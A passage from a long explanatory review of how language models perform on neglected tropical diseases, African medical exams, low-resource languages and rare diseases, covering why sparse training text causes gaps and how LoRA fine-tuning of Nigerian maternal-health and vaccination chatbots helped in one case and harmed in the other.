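da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight large language models for visceral leishmaniasis*, tried seven models that a hospital can run on its own computers, using eight vignettes. DeepSeek-R1 70B listed leishmaniasis for all eight, Falcon 180B for six and Llama 2 70B for one. GPT-4 had also found six in an earlier test. Six out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 93%, so DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4 could be luck. The kinds of failure are more informative. Phi-3 mini invented diseases,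 Llama 2 gave vague answers, and Meditron did not attempt the task.

Both tests are small, but their more basic weakness is that every patient had one of the two diseases. A model that listed both diseases for everyone with a fever would score 100%. A better test would include patients with blood cancers and other conditions that resemble leishmaniasis, and would count how often the model wrongly suggests leishmaniasis.

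Tests on such diseases are scarce. Farquhar (2026) reviewed 516 studies of generative AI in infectious disease and counted 132 on COVID-19 and none on neglected tropical diseases, a group of infections that mainly affect poor populations and attract little research. At least two such studies exist, TRINDs and the earlier GPT-4 test on leishmaniasis, both from 2024. Farquhar selected studies with automated rules, which may have missed or misclassified these two, but the imbalance is probably real.

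### Exam questions from African medical schools

Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 questions in English for *AfriMed-QA* from 621 contributors, most of them in Africa. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, nearly all from medical school professors, and 10,000 are questions a member of the public might ask. The team told contributors to use African sources and leave out material for the US licensing exam. It then tested 30 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

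The table compares accuracy on the African multiple-choice questions with accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US exam. The later results come from *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), except those for GPT-OSS-120B, which come from *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026).

| Model | US questions | African questions | Difference (points) |
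|---|---|---|---|
| **Original tests** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | −5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.1% | 73.8% | −4.3 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 58.6% | 66.6% | +8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.7% | 47.2% | −2.5 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 46.7% | 45.0% | −1.8 |
| **Later tests** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 82.5% | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 90.0% | 85.7% | −4.3 |
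| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 85.6% | −7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 79.5% | −13.1 |

GPT-4o scored differently in the two rounds, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. Of the 29 models that Olatunji and colleagues tested on both sets, 21 did worse on the African questions. The gap persists in the 2025 models, although they score higher on the African questions than most earlier models.

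The test doesn't establish that the models have too little knowledge of African medicine. Most of the African questions have five options and the US questions have four, but this explains little of the gap in scores. An extra option would lower GPT-4o's score by less than one point if it guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer. Familiarity with the US questions may matter more, because they had been online for years, whereas the African ones were new.

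Two further results suggest that the African exam questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to region. The models did better on questions that mention an African place than on the professors' questions, perhaps because trainees wrote most of the questions that mention a place. And when clinicians rated GPT-4o's answers for correctness, the answers they thought required local expertise averaged 4.76 out of 5, against 4.72 for all its answers.

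Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret, because each country's questions covered a different mix of specialties. GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan questions correctly, 85% of the Malawian, 82% of the Ghanaian, 73% of the Nigerian and 70% of the South African. But all 54 South African questions were about paediatrics, and the Nigerian set had 243 questions on pathology while the Kenyan set had none. Models were weaker in both of those specialties. They also did comparatively badly in surgery, infectious diseases, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Clinics in poor districts depend heavily on these specialties, so models may do worse there than their overall scores suggest.

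Medical models mostly did worse than general models of the same size. OpenBioLLM 70B scored 7 points below Llama 3 70B on the African questions, and BioMistral 7B scored 4 to 7 points below two versions of Mistral 7B. Some of this gap came from models failing to follow instructions. Under one prompt, the scoring software could not extract an answer choice from 456 of OpenBioLLM 8B's responses.

Later evidence on medical models is mixed. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) shows that MedGemma scored higher than the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size on a set of medical exams that includes AfriMed-QA. But in Xia's *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), MedGemma 1.5 4B correctly diagnosed 54–58% of 400 hospital cases from Shanghai, while Gemma 3 4B correctly diagnosed 63–66%. Medical training may help more with exam questions than with patients' records,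 but two comparisons are too few to be sure.

Members of the public also rated the models' answers to everyday health questions. They gave most models more than 4 out of 5 for relevance, but every model averaged below 2 for reflecting the local African context. Although many of the questions may not have needed local detail, this rating comes closer than the exam scores to measuring whether a small clinic could act on a correct reply.

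### The patient's language

AfriMed-QA is entirely in English. When a researcher translated the 52 original TRINDs cases into French, Gemini Ultra's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 46.0%, even though French is well represented online.

Newer models perform better, but only the best of them do so in every language tested. *HealMed* (2026) tests 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. On questions with fixed answers, the models scored an average of 6 percentage points lower in Thai than in English, 15 lower in Swahili and 29 lower in Zulu. The drop was much smaller for five commercial models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and o4-mini), which averaged 79–84% across these three languages, at most 5.5 points below their averages in the other six. None of the open or medical models averaged more than 60% across the three.

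Open models are the ones a hospital can fine-tune and run on its own computers, but their overall scores are a poor guide to choosing among them. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B each averaged about 65% across nine languages. In the less-resourced languages, however, Qwen's score dropped 27 points and Gemma's dropped 10. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), which compares 56 models, also shows that open models score much lower in Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

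Written answers got worse in similar ways. An LLM judge scored 10% of the English answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% of the Swahili answers and 60% of the Zulu ones. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed two languages. GPT-5.4 again scored about as well in the less-resourced languages (4.35) as in the better-resourced ones (4.31).

HealMed is a translated exam, which suits its purpose because the medical content stays the same across languages. A lower score in Zulu then reflects the language, provided that the translation is good. Two medical experts checked every translated question, and their corrections changed accuracy by an average of about 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. A five-point gap between languages could therefore come from the translation alone if nobody has checked it.

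People also speak the same language differently. Xia rewrote each of the 400 Shanghai cases in six styles, including dialect, simple words and anxious repetition, and produced English versions. The style barely affected the accuracy of the strongest models of late 2026. Across the six styles in Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.9–99.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 97.5–98.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon in 96.7–97.8%, and the English results were similar. But the cases covered only 35 common conditions, and every version contained the same medical facts in a single message. A frightened patient may leave out the decisive fact, and in a conversation the wording can also affect the model's next question.

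### Advice for health workers

In the Nigerian fever test, Gabriel and colleagues asked six models whether to refer each patient within the hour, refer the patient the same day, or treat at the health centre. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, chose correctly in 67.5% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 59.5%, Llama 3.3 70B in 43% and Llama 3.1 8B in 39%. Half the cases were emergencies, so referring every patient within the hour would have been correct in 50% of cases, more than either of the older Llama models achieved.

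All six models also scored 100% on safety because none advised treating an emergency at the health centre. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because two of the models almost never answered in the required format and the scoring counted their missing answers as safe. Advice to send a patient with meningitis to hospital later in the day also passed. One author set the correct answers, and he owns a product that uses Claude Sonnet. Independent clinicians should check his answers before anyone relies on the ranking.

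In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. Over three weeks, the workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, for reasons such as missing information or poor sound, which left 5,609. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses then wrote answers as if running an advice line, and the models answered the same questions.

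Six senior Rwandan doctors graded the answers to 506 of the questions on 11 measures, including medical accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context. All five models scored significantly higher than the local clinicians on every measure. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. For 105 of the questions, the whole exchange was in Kinyarwanda. Meditron-70B's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians.

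*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* reports a similar result with slightly newer models. It compares GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3 with Kenyan clinicians on 507 vignettes. Doctors graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians scored lower in 9 of 11 areas. For agreement with guidelines, they averaged 2.86 out of 5, while the models averaged 4.25 to 4.72. The clinicians did comparatively well on relevance to the local context, one of only two areas where they had a better than 90% chance of a good rating.

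### Weaker than on US exams, stronger than local clinicians

As with rare diseases, a model can have gaps in its regional knowledge and still do better than the available clinicians. A lower score on an African exam than on a US one shows a developer that the model needs work, but the comparison with clinicians is more relevant to a health ministry deciding whether to offer the model.

That comparison probably favours the models, because it rewards thorough writing. Rwandan general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. A doctor who writes "refer her today" may have given the right advice and still lose marks for omissions. The 20 clinicians in Rwanda also answered 5,422 questions between them, about 270 each, which discourages long replies. Unlike in a real consultation, they could not examine the patient or ask follow-up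 questions.

In another respect the comparison is too hard on the models. The advice line in the Rwandan study was hypothetical, and a health worker without one has to decide alone. A model could be worse than a good doctor and still help that worker make better decisions. A randomised trial at 16 Kenyan facilities, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, examined the separate question of whether patients benefit.

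High average grades can also hide rare, dangerous mistakes. If each of Rwanda's approximately 60,000 community health workers asked a model one question every working day, it would answer roughly 15 million questions a year. Even if the graders had found no dangerous answers among the 506, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or nearly 90,000 dangerous answers a year.

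## How the training text produces the gaps

A model has less text from which to learn a rare or regional disease than a common one. During training, software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is the loss:

loss = −log P<sub>w</sub>(next token | preceding text)

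A fact that appears in thousands of documents shifts the model's weights in much the same direction thousands of times. Badhe and colleagues describe the expected shift as proportional to how often the fact occurs in the corpus. Frequent facts also appear in more varied forms. Textbooks, news reports and patient forums all connect influenza with fever, so many different questions can lead the model to that connection. When only three case reports cover an obscure disease, far fewer questions can lead the model to the facts in them.

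Weakly learned facts are also easier to lose, because later training on other text can overwrite them. A model represents more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so concepts overlap, and Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work in which rare concepts are most affected by this interference. The training loss also favors common answers. If most sentences about a child's skin sore end by naming a common infection, predicting that infection keeps the average loss low, even though it is wrong for the one sentence about Buruli ulcer.

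### Document counts and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect with trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus had around 10 such documents and more than 55% when it had around 10,000.

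The count is only a rough measure of how often the training text states a fact. Of the 300 documents the team read, 33% contained the whole answer and another 27% contained something relevant, so ten documents may hold only three or four clear statements of the fact. But among questions with fewer than five documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, neither the number that mentioned only the subject nor the number that mentioned only the answer predicted accuracy. By analogy, a thousand pages that only list Buruli ulcer among neglected diseases would do little to help a model connect it with a painless lump.

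Questions about obscure facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also tested for cause by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and training a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents were deleted. It hardly changed on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, because both models did badly on those. The second model was trained on about 30% less text and was slightly worse overall, but this probably explains only a small part of the drop.

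Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a simpler measure of popularity, the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They created about 14,000 questions and tested ten models on them. OpenAI's GPT-3 (the davinci-003 version, from late 2022) answered 35% correctly, against 25% for the much smaller GPT-NeoX 20B. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the scores were 19% and 16%, so the larger model's advantage came mostly from popular subjects.

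Mallen and colleagues also found that models could guess some kinds of answer, such as a person's country, from the name alone. Tests of medical knowledge have the same weakness. A model that has learned nothing about an enzyme deficiency can often give its inheritance pattern correctly, because most enzyme deficiencies are recessive. Questions about the disease's specific findings are a better test of what the model has learned.

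Both teams doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is about 600,000 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has. The forecast assumed that training methods would stay the same, and models have since improved much faster than it implied.

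### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when its weights contain the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about the next statement. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. A model passed the recall test only if it was right more than half the time on all four versions.

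GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
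| Stored the fact | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled it directly, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Stored and recalled it directly | 59.8% | 84.2% | 24.4 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Most of the 24-point gap came from failures of recall. If Gemini had stored the obscure facts as reliably as the popular ones, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points.

Reasoning before answering raised recall of stored facts by 20 points for obscure pages and 11 for popular ones. Across the models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but failed to recall when answering directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. This suggests reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it already has.

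Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded close to the source text with natural rephrasings and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text and 74% when it ran in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder for most models.

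This matters for diagnosis because medical texts usually go from the disease to its findings ("Buruli ulcer often begins as a painless lump"), while a chatbot given a patient's description has to go from the findings to the disease. That could be one cause of the failure, described earlier, to use a known fact. But reversed questions about single facts are much simpler than diagnoses, so the size of the effect could be quite different in medicine.

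Small models fail to store many facts in the first place. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the largest, which has 27 billion. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers should therefore expect it to lack more facts than a leading commercial model would.

Even for the leading models, the 94.5% figure probably does not apply to ultra-rare diseases. Many training corpora include even seldom-viewed Wikipedia pages, whereas the best description of an ultra-rare disease may be in one journal article. Reasoning helps little on ultra-rare diseases (only 1.9 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), perhaps because many of the facts are missing, or because combining a dozen findings into a diagnosis is harder than recalling one fact.

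### What the corpora contain

Leading AI companies no longer publish their training corpora, so the best figures on what such corpora contain come from older, open ones. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus from 2020, combines 22 mainly English sources. Papers and abstracts from PubMed Central and PubMed make up roughly 13% of it, a large share for a general corpus. ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM language model, was designed to be multilingual, but English still makes up about 30% of its 1.6 terabytes.

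Adding another corpus of the same kind adds little new information. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five English corpora, and the rankings were very similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). A fact that is scarce in one large web collection is usually scarce in the others, and a district's case register that nobody has put online is missing from all of them.

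Old articles also stay online after treatment advice changes. Doctors used to treat Buruli ulcer with streptomycin injections, but since 2017 the World Health Organization has recommended tablets instead. A model can learn the outdated treatment from many more documents than the current one, so training it on more text about the disease would not necessarily help.

The amount of text about a disease does not closely follow how many people have it. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often terms for 89 diseases appear in the Pile near words for demographic groups. It found consistent US prevalence figures for only 15 of the diseases. The table gives six of those 15 diseases, with prevalence averaged over men and women.

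| Condition | US prevalence per 10,000 people | Mentions near a word for men or women | Mentions per unit of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deafness | 1,540 | 51,000 | 33 |
| Arthritis | 2,130 | 251,000 | 118 |
| High blood pressure | 2,570 | 502,000 | 195 |
| Asthma | 755 | 231,000 | 306 |
| Diabetes | 955 | 807,000 | 845 |
| Heart attack | 305 | 494,000 | 1,618 |

Relative to prevalence, the Pile mentions heart attacks about 50 times as often as deafness. Some of this difference may come from the search terms, since people with poor hearing may not call it deafness. But heart attacks kill people and attract much research, so it is unsurprising that they are mentioned more. All six conditions in the table are common, so it doesn't directly measure how far the amount of text on rare diseases is out of proportion to their prevalence.

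Comparisons between ethnic groups need more care, because the groups differ greatly in size and the software also counted "white" in phrases such as "white blood cells". White people were the group most often mentioned for 87 of the 89 diseases, although Indigenous Americans have the highest measured rate for 10 of the 15 with prevalence data. The United States has roughly 60 white residents for every Indigenous one. Given the two groups' diabetes rates, one would expect about 22 white patients for each Indigenous patient, but the Pile has only about 10 mentions of white people near diabetes for each mention of Indigenous people. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) reports a similar count with a clearer case of neglect, in which Hispanic people are rarely mentioned near tuberculosis despite having a high rate of the disease.

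Medical writing can also give rare diseases too much space, because doctors publish and teach unusual cases. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, rare diseases account for 46% of radiology teaching cases but only 9% of cases from actual practice. In the teaching set, nine of the ten models tested did better on rare diseases than on common ones. The rare cases may have unusually clear signs, or the models may have been trained on them. A rare disease that has distinctive signs and often appears in teaching collections can therefore be easier for a model to diagnose than a common disease with vague signs.

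A developer who relies on standard benchmarks may not notice what the training text lacks. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that malaria accounts for 0.21% of the questions in a large set of health benchmarks and tuberculosis for 0.13%, although together the two diseases kill more than 1.8 million people a year.

### Learning the wrong odds

A model that minimised its loss perfectly would reproduce the proportions in its corpus. If 99 of every 100 passages that described certain findings went on to name influenza, the model would give influenza a probability of 99%. That would be right for a clinic only if people wrote about diseases in proportion to how often the clinic's patients had them.

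Scrub typhus is a mite-borne infection that is endemic in parts of rural Asia. In an invented example, a patient with a fever and headache has either scrub typhus or influenza, and these symptoms are twice as likely with scrub typhus as with influenza. The model has learned odds of 1 to 99 for scrub typhus against influenza, but at the patient's clinic the odds are 1 to 4.

| | Model | Rural clinic |
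|---|---|---|
| Odds before seeing the findings | 1 to 99 | 1 to 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of the findings | 2 | 2 |
| Odds after seeing the findings | 2 to 99 | 2 to 4 |
| Probability of scrub typhus | 2% | 33% |

As in the Buruli example, wrong odds cause an error even though the model has learned the disease well. Recall@1 would not reveal this error, because influenza is the more likely diagnosis in both columns. Of 100 such patients at the clinic, about 33 have scrub typhus, which a cheap antibiotic can cure. A model that puts the risk at 2% is unlikely to suggest a test or treatment.

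Strong evidence makes the starting odds less important. Many patients with scrub typhus develop a dark scab where the mite bit them. If that scab were 50 times as likely with scrub typhus as with influenza, and independent of the other findings, the model's estimate would rise to 50% and the clinic's to 96%. Either estimate would justify treatment. Wrong starting odds therefore do the most harm early in an illness, when the findings are vague.

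Models can also adjust their odds when the input names a place, as the drop in accuracy on the San Francisco versions of TRINDs suggests. It is less clear how closely their default odds follow the corpus. *Cross-Care* examined Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. It measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups for each disease. The rankings barely correlated with actual prevalence. They matched the counts in the Pile somewhat better, especially for gender, but the match was generally weaker in larger models. Rankings were no more accurate for diseases with more mentions.

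This method may measure the effect of wording as much as any medical association. Llama 3 70B, a newer model in the same study, ranked Asian people first for all 15 diseases with prevalence data, although they actually have the lowest rate of the five groups for 11 of them. The order was nearly identical for arthritis, COVID-19 and diabetes, which suggests that the model assigns higher probability to some versions of the sentence whatever the disease. The study also compares groups within one country, so it does not test whether a model underestimates the likelihood of scrub typhus in a rural clinic. It is good evidence that the sentence probabilities are a poor guide to prevalence, but only weak evidence that they come directly from mention counts.

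### Does corpus frequency explain the gap?

The trivia experiments show that how often a fact appears in the training text affects recall, but not how much of the gap on rare diseases this explains. Jiang and colleagues tried to estimate that share by comparing diseases that differ in prevalence but are mentioned about equally often. They could not count mentions in the models' training text, so they used the number of patients with each disease in Phenopacket Store instead.

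Without any adjustment, the models' average accuracy per disease was 15.9 percentage points higher on less rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones. Comparing only diseases with equal numbers of patient records reduced the difference to 15.1 points. Pairing each less rare disease with the ultra-rare disease closest to it in number of records left 13 pairs, with a difference of 16.9 points. The gap remained for all seven models under both methods.

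The number of records for a disease probably doesn't closely track the amount of training text about it. If it did, frequency would explain very little of the gap. But curators may have added a dozen patients for each of two diseases, one with a chapter in every textbook and several patient charities, the other mentioned only in the reports those patients came from. Matching diseases by number of records would leave most of that difference in place. The result therefore shows that the number of published cases in this collection does not explain the gap, but the number of mentions in the training text still might.

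The small number of pairs adds uncertainty. The team calculated that 13 pairs could reliably detect a difference of at least 11.8 points. If that calculation assumes the usual 80% power, the true difference between the matched diseases could be from about 9 to 25 points. At the lower end, even this crude measure of frequency would explain nearly half of the gap.

The RareArena results described earlier point towards corpus frequency as the cause of the gaps, but neither study separates how common a disease is from how often the training text mentions it. A better test would repeat the deletion experiment of Kandpal and colleagues with diseases, by removing the documents that link a well-known disease to its findings and retraining the model. If the model then did as badly on that disease as on an ultra-rare one, corpus frequency would be the main cause.

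A disease's *fame* is closely related to its corpus frequency but can differ greatly from its prevalence. Progeria, which makes children appear to age rapidly, affects only a few hundred people worldwide but is the subject of films and news stories. In Phenopacket Store, fame and prevalence mostly go together. Five diseases, including neurofibromatosis type 1, supply 60% of the less rare cases. Comparing famous ultra-rare diseases with obscure but less rare ones would help separate the effects of fame and prevalence.

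The disease profiles suggest that *overlapping symptoms* do not make ultra-rare diseases inherently harder to identify. About 25% of the rarest diseases have at least one finding that no other disease in the database has, compared with 18% of the more common ones. The phenotype ranker did not depend on these unique findings, since deleting all of them left its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases at 24%. When Jiang and colleagues kept only findings that more than 100 diseases share, it still scored 17%, well above every small language model. These scores use the more lenient correction for shared sources, so they may be too high.

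Jiang and colleagues favour *failure to use evidence in the input* as the explanation. They argue that the ranker's lead over the small models shows that the input contained enough evidence. But the ranker also had a profile of every disease to compare the findings with, while the models had only their weights. A model that had never learned a disease's profile could not identify the disease from a list of findings, so it would fail in the same way.

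The ranker's advantage also depends on the cases. It scored 9.7%, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning, on 2,441 ultra-rare cases where the patient's own publication did not support any of the matching findings in the disease's profile. The ranker was at a disadvantage because those diseases had much thinner profiles. The large model must have drawn on knowledge in its weights, so missing facts are a more likely explanation for the small models' failures than for its own.

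## Fine-tuning on local health data and rare-disease cases

A small model that misses Buruli ulcer because it learned too little about the disease might improve if trained on more text about it. General medical training made little difference on ultra-rare diseases in the tests described earlier, but developers can also fine-tune a model on narrower data, such as one country's health advice or thousands of rare-disease cases. The results range from a clear gain to a chatbot that gave more dangerous advice after fine-tuning than before.

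### Preparing the data and the test

A developer first gathers sources for the model to learn from, such as national guidelines, case reports or the logs of an earlier chatbot. Someone has to check their dates, since an old page on Buruli ulcer would teach the model to recommend streptomycin injections, which are no longer the standard treatment.

The developer then turns the sources into examples, each with an input and the answer the model should give. The input might be, "A child has a painless lump on her arm that has become an ulcer. What should I suspect?" The answer would be Buruli ulcer, with an explanation of how to confirm it. Models recall facts less well in the reverse of the order they learned them, so it probably helps to include questions that go from findings to disease as well as from disease to findings.

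Many teams use a language model to write training examples, which is quick but produces repetitive text. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, examined 2.51 billion tokens that language models had produced from 167,034 patient narratives. Only 10.9% of the tokens were unique content. Two-thirds were copies of the narratives, which the software attached to each extracted item. This copying gives the most weight to patients with long, complicated histories, because they generate the most items. Removing duplicates before training made a smaller model better at recognizing diseases on outside tests, though not reliably for rare diseases.

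A chatbot that holds conversations may also need dialogues to train on, but real consultations are private. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and Lukkarinen (2026) describe how students of nursing, podiatry and other health subjects acted out consultations in Finnish and transcribed them under their teachers' supervision. The researchers used this small dataset to train a model to document consultations. That task does not test medical knowledge, but role-play could produce dialogues in any language that lacks them. The researchers tested the model with seven-fold cross-validation, a common method for small datasets. They divided the data into seven parts and trained seven times, each time testing on the part they had left out.

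Next, clinicians compare the examples with the sources. At one minute per example, checking 36,000 examples would take 600 hours. A team that can check only some of them should start with those on doses, referrals and drug storage, where mistakes are most dangerous.

The developer should set aside the test material before writing any examples. Otherwise, a language model might write five versions of the same question, and a random split might put four in the training set and one in the test. A good score would then show only that the fine-tuned model had memorised the answer. Keeping everything from one patient or document on the same side of the split prevents this. The test should also cover common conditions, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at those.

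After training, the original model and the fine-tuned one answer the same test questions, and graders score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A score for the fine-tuned model alone would not show whether the training had helped.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. To each original matrix W<sub>0</sub>, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, added the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

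W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r) × BA

W<sub>0</sub> has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses the rank *r*, and the constant α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the model's answers are unchanged when training begins.

For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original number. The low rank also limits what the model can learn, because BA can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

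For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The added matrices, together called an adapter, took up 35 megabytes in one set-up. A hospital could therefore keep one base model with a separate adapter for each department, and remove any adapter that proved harmful. Alternatively, it could add BA to W<sub>0</sub> permanently, and the model would run as fast as the original.

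An adapter can store only a limited amount of new knowledge, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that this limit rises with the adapter's rank. With a high enough rank, LoRA can match full training, as it did in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) when Google's Gemma 3 1B was tested on events before and after its original training data ended. But *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) shows that rank is an unreliable guide to how much of its capacity an adapter uses in training. A developer whose adapter has not learned enough can try a higher rank, but it may not help.

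### Two chatbots in Nigeria

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, runs WhatsApp chatbots for mothers. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at rank 16 to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model released in July 2024, into two models for HelpMum. MamaBot-Llama covers maternal health, and Vax-Llama covers vaccination.

The maternal-health dataset had more than 36,000 question-answer pairs. Clinicians curated about 32% of it, including a Nigerian doctor's guide to each week of pregnancy. The rest came from the logs of HelpMum's existing chatbot and from web pages by organisations such as the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which GPT-4o turned into questions and answers. The vaccination dataset had just over 9,000 pairs. GPT-4o generated about 89% of them from web pages, the others came from chatbot logs, and clinicians contributed none.

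Two Nigerian doctors then reviewed answers to 100 questions on each subject, without knowing which model had written them. They graded the answers from 1 to 5 and flagged critical issues. The table shows some of the average grades and all the issue counts.

| | Maternal health, original | Maternal health, fine-tuned | Vaccination, original | Vaccination, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average grades** | | | | |
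| Overall | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Medical accuracy | 4.17 | 4.38 | 4.57 | 4.34 |
| Safety | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| Fit with African context | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| **Critical issues** | | | | |
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Unsuitable for the context | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

Fine-tuning improved every grade for maternal health and lowered every grade for vaccination. About two-thirds of the safety concerns about the vaccination model involved the cold chain, the system that keeps vaccines refrigerated until use. One doctor noted that the model overestimated how long a health worker has to use a mixed vaccine during a power cut.

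The evidence of harm on vaccination is stronger than the evidence of benefit on maternal health. If the flags were independent, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the 14 and 7 on maternal health about one time in five, but a split as uneven as the 13 and 38 on vaccination less than one time in a thousand. Both doctors could have flagged the same answer, so the flags may not be independent, but even then chance probably wouldn't explain the rise on vaccination.

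Ajibade and colleagues suggest that the vaccination model declined because it lacked clinician-curated data. This is plausible, but the datasets also differed in size and subject. The original model was already better at vaccination, so its scores had less room to rise and more room to fall. The team could have isolated the effect of clinicians' work by training two vaccination models on equally large datasets, only one of which clinicians had checked.

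The doctors who graded the answers were co-authors employed by HelpMum. The study hid the models' names from them, but they may have recognised the style or content of HelpMum's material. This is a bigger concern for the maternal-health result, because the vaccination result went against their employer's interest. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test questions, so the test may miss problems that real mothers would raise.

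The doctors preferred the fine-tuned model in 78% of maternal-health cases. On vaccination, they liked the two models about equally (4.16 and 4.14 out of 5), even though one had nearly three times as many critical issues, so their general preferences would not have revealed this difference.

A project in Uganda had similar aims but tested its model less thoroughly. *Aletheia* (2026) reports substantial gains on African clinical scenarios after fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model that works offline. Most of the training cases came from hand-written templates, and the test covered only ten categories of case and was scored automatically. The gains may therefore reflect familiarity with the templates more than medical knowledge.

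### RaDaR and its synthetic cases

HelpMum's models give health advice, whereas RaDaR, released in June 2026, suggests diagnoses for patients who may have a rare disease. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe RaDaR in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They started from a 32-billion-parameter model that many hospitals could run themselves and trained it on 49,170 real cases from RareArena and 104,666 synthetic ones.

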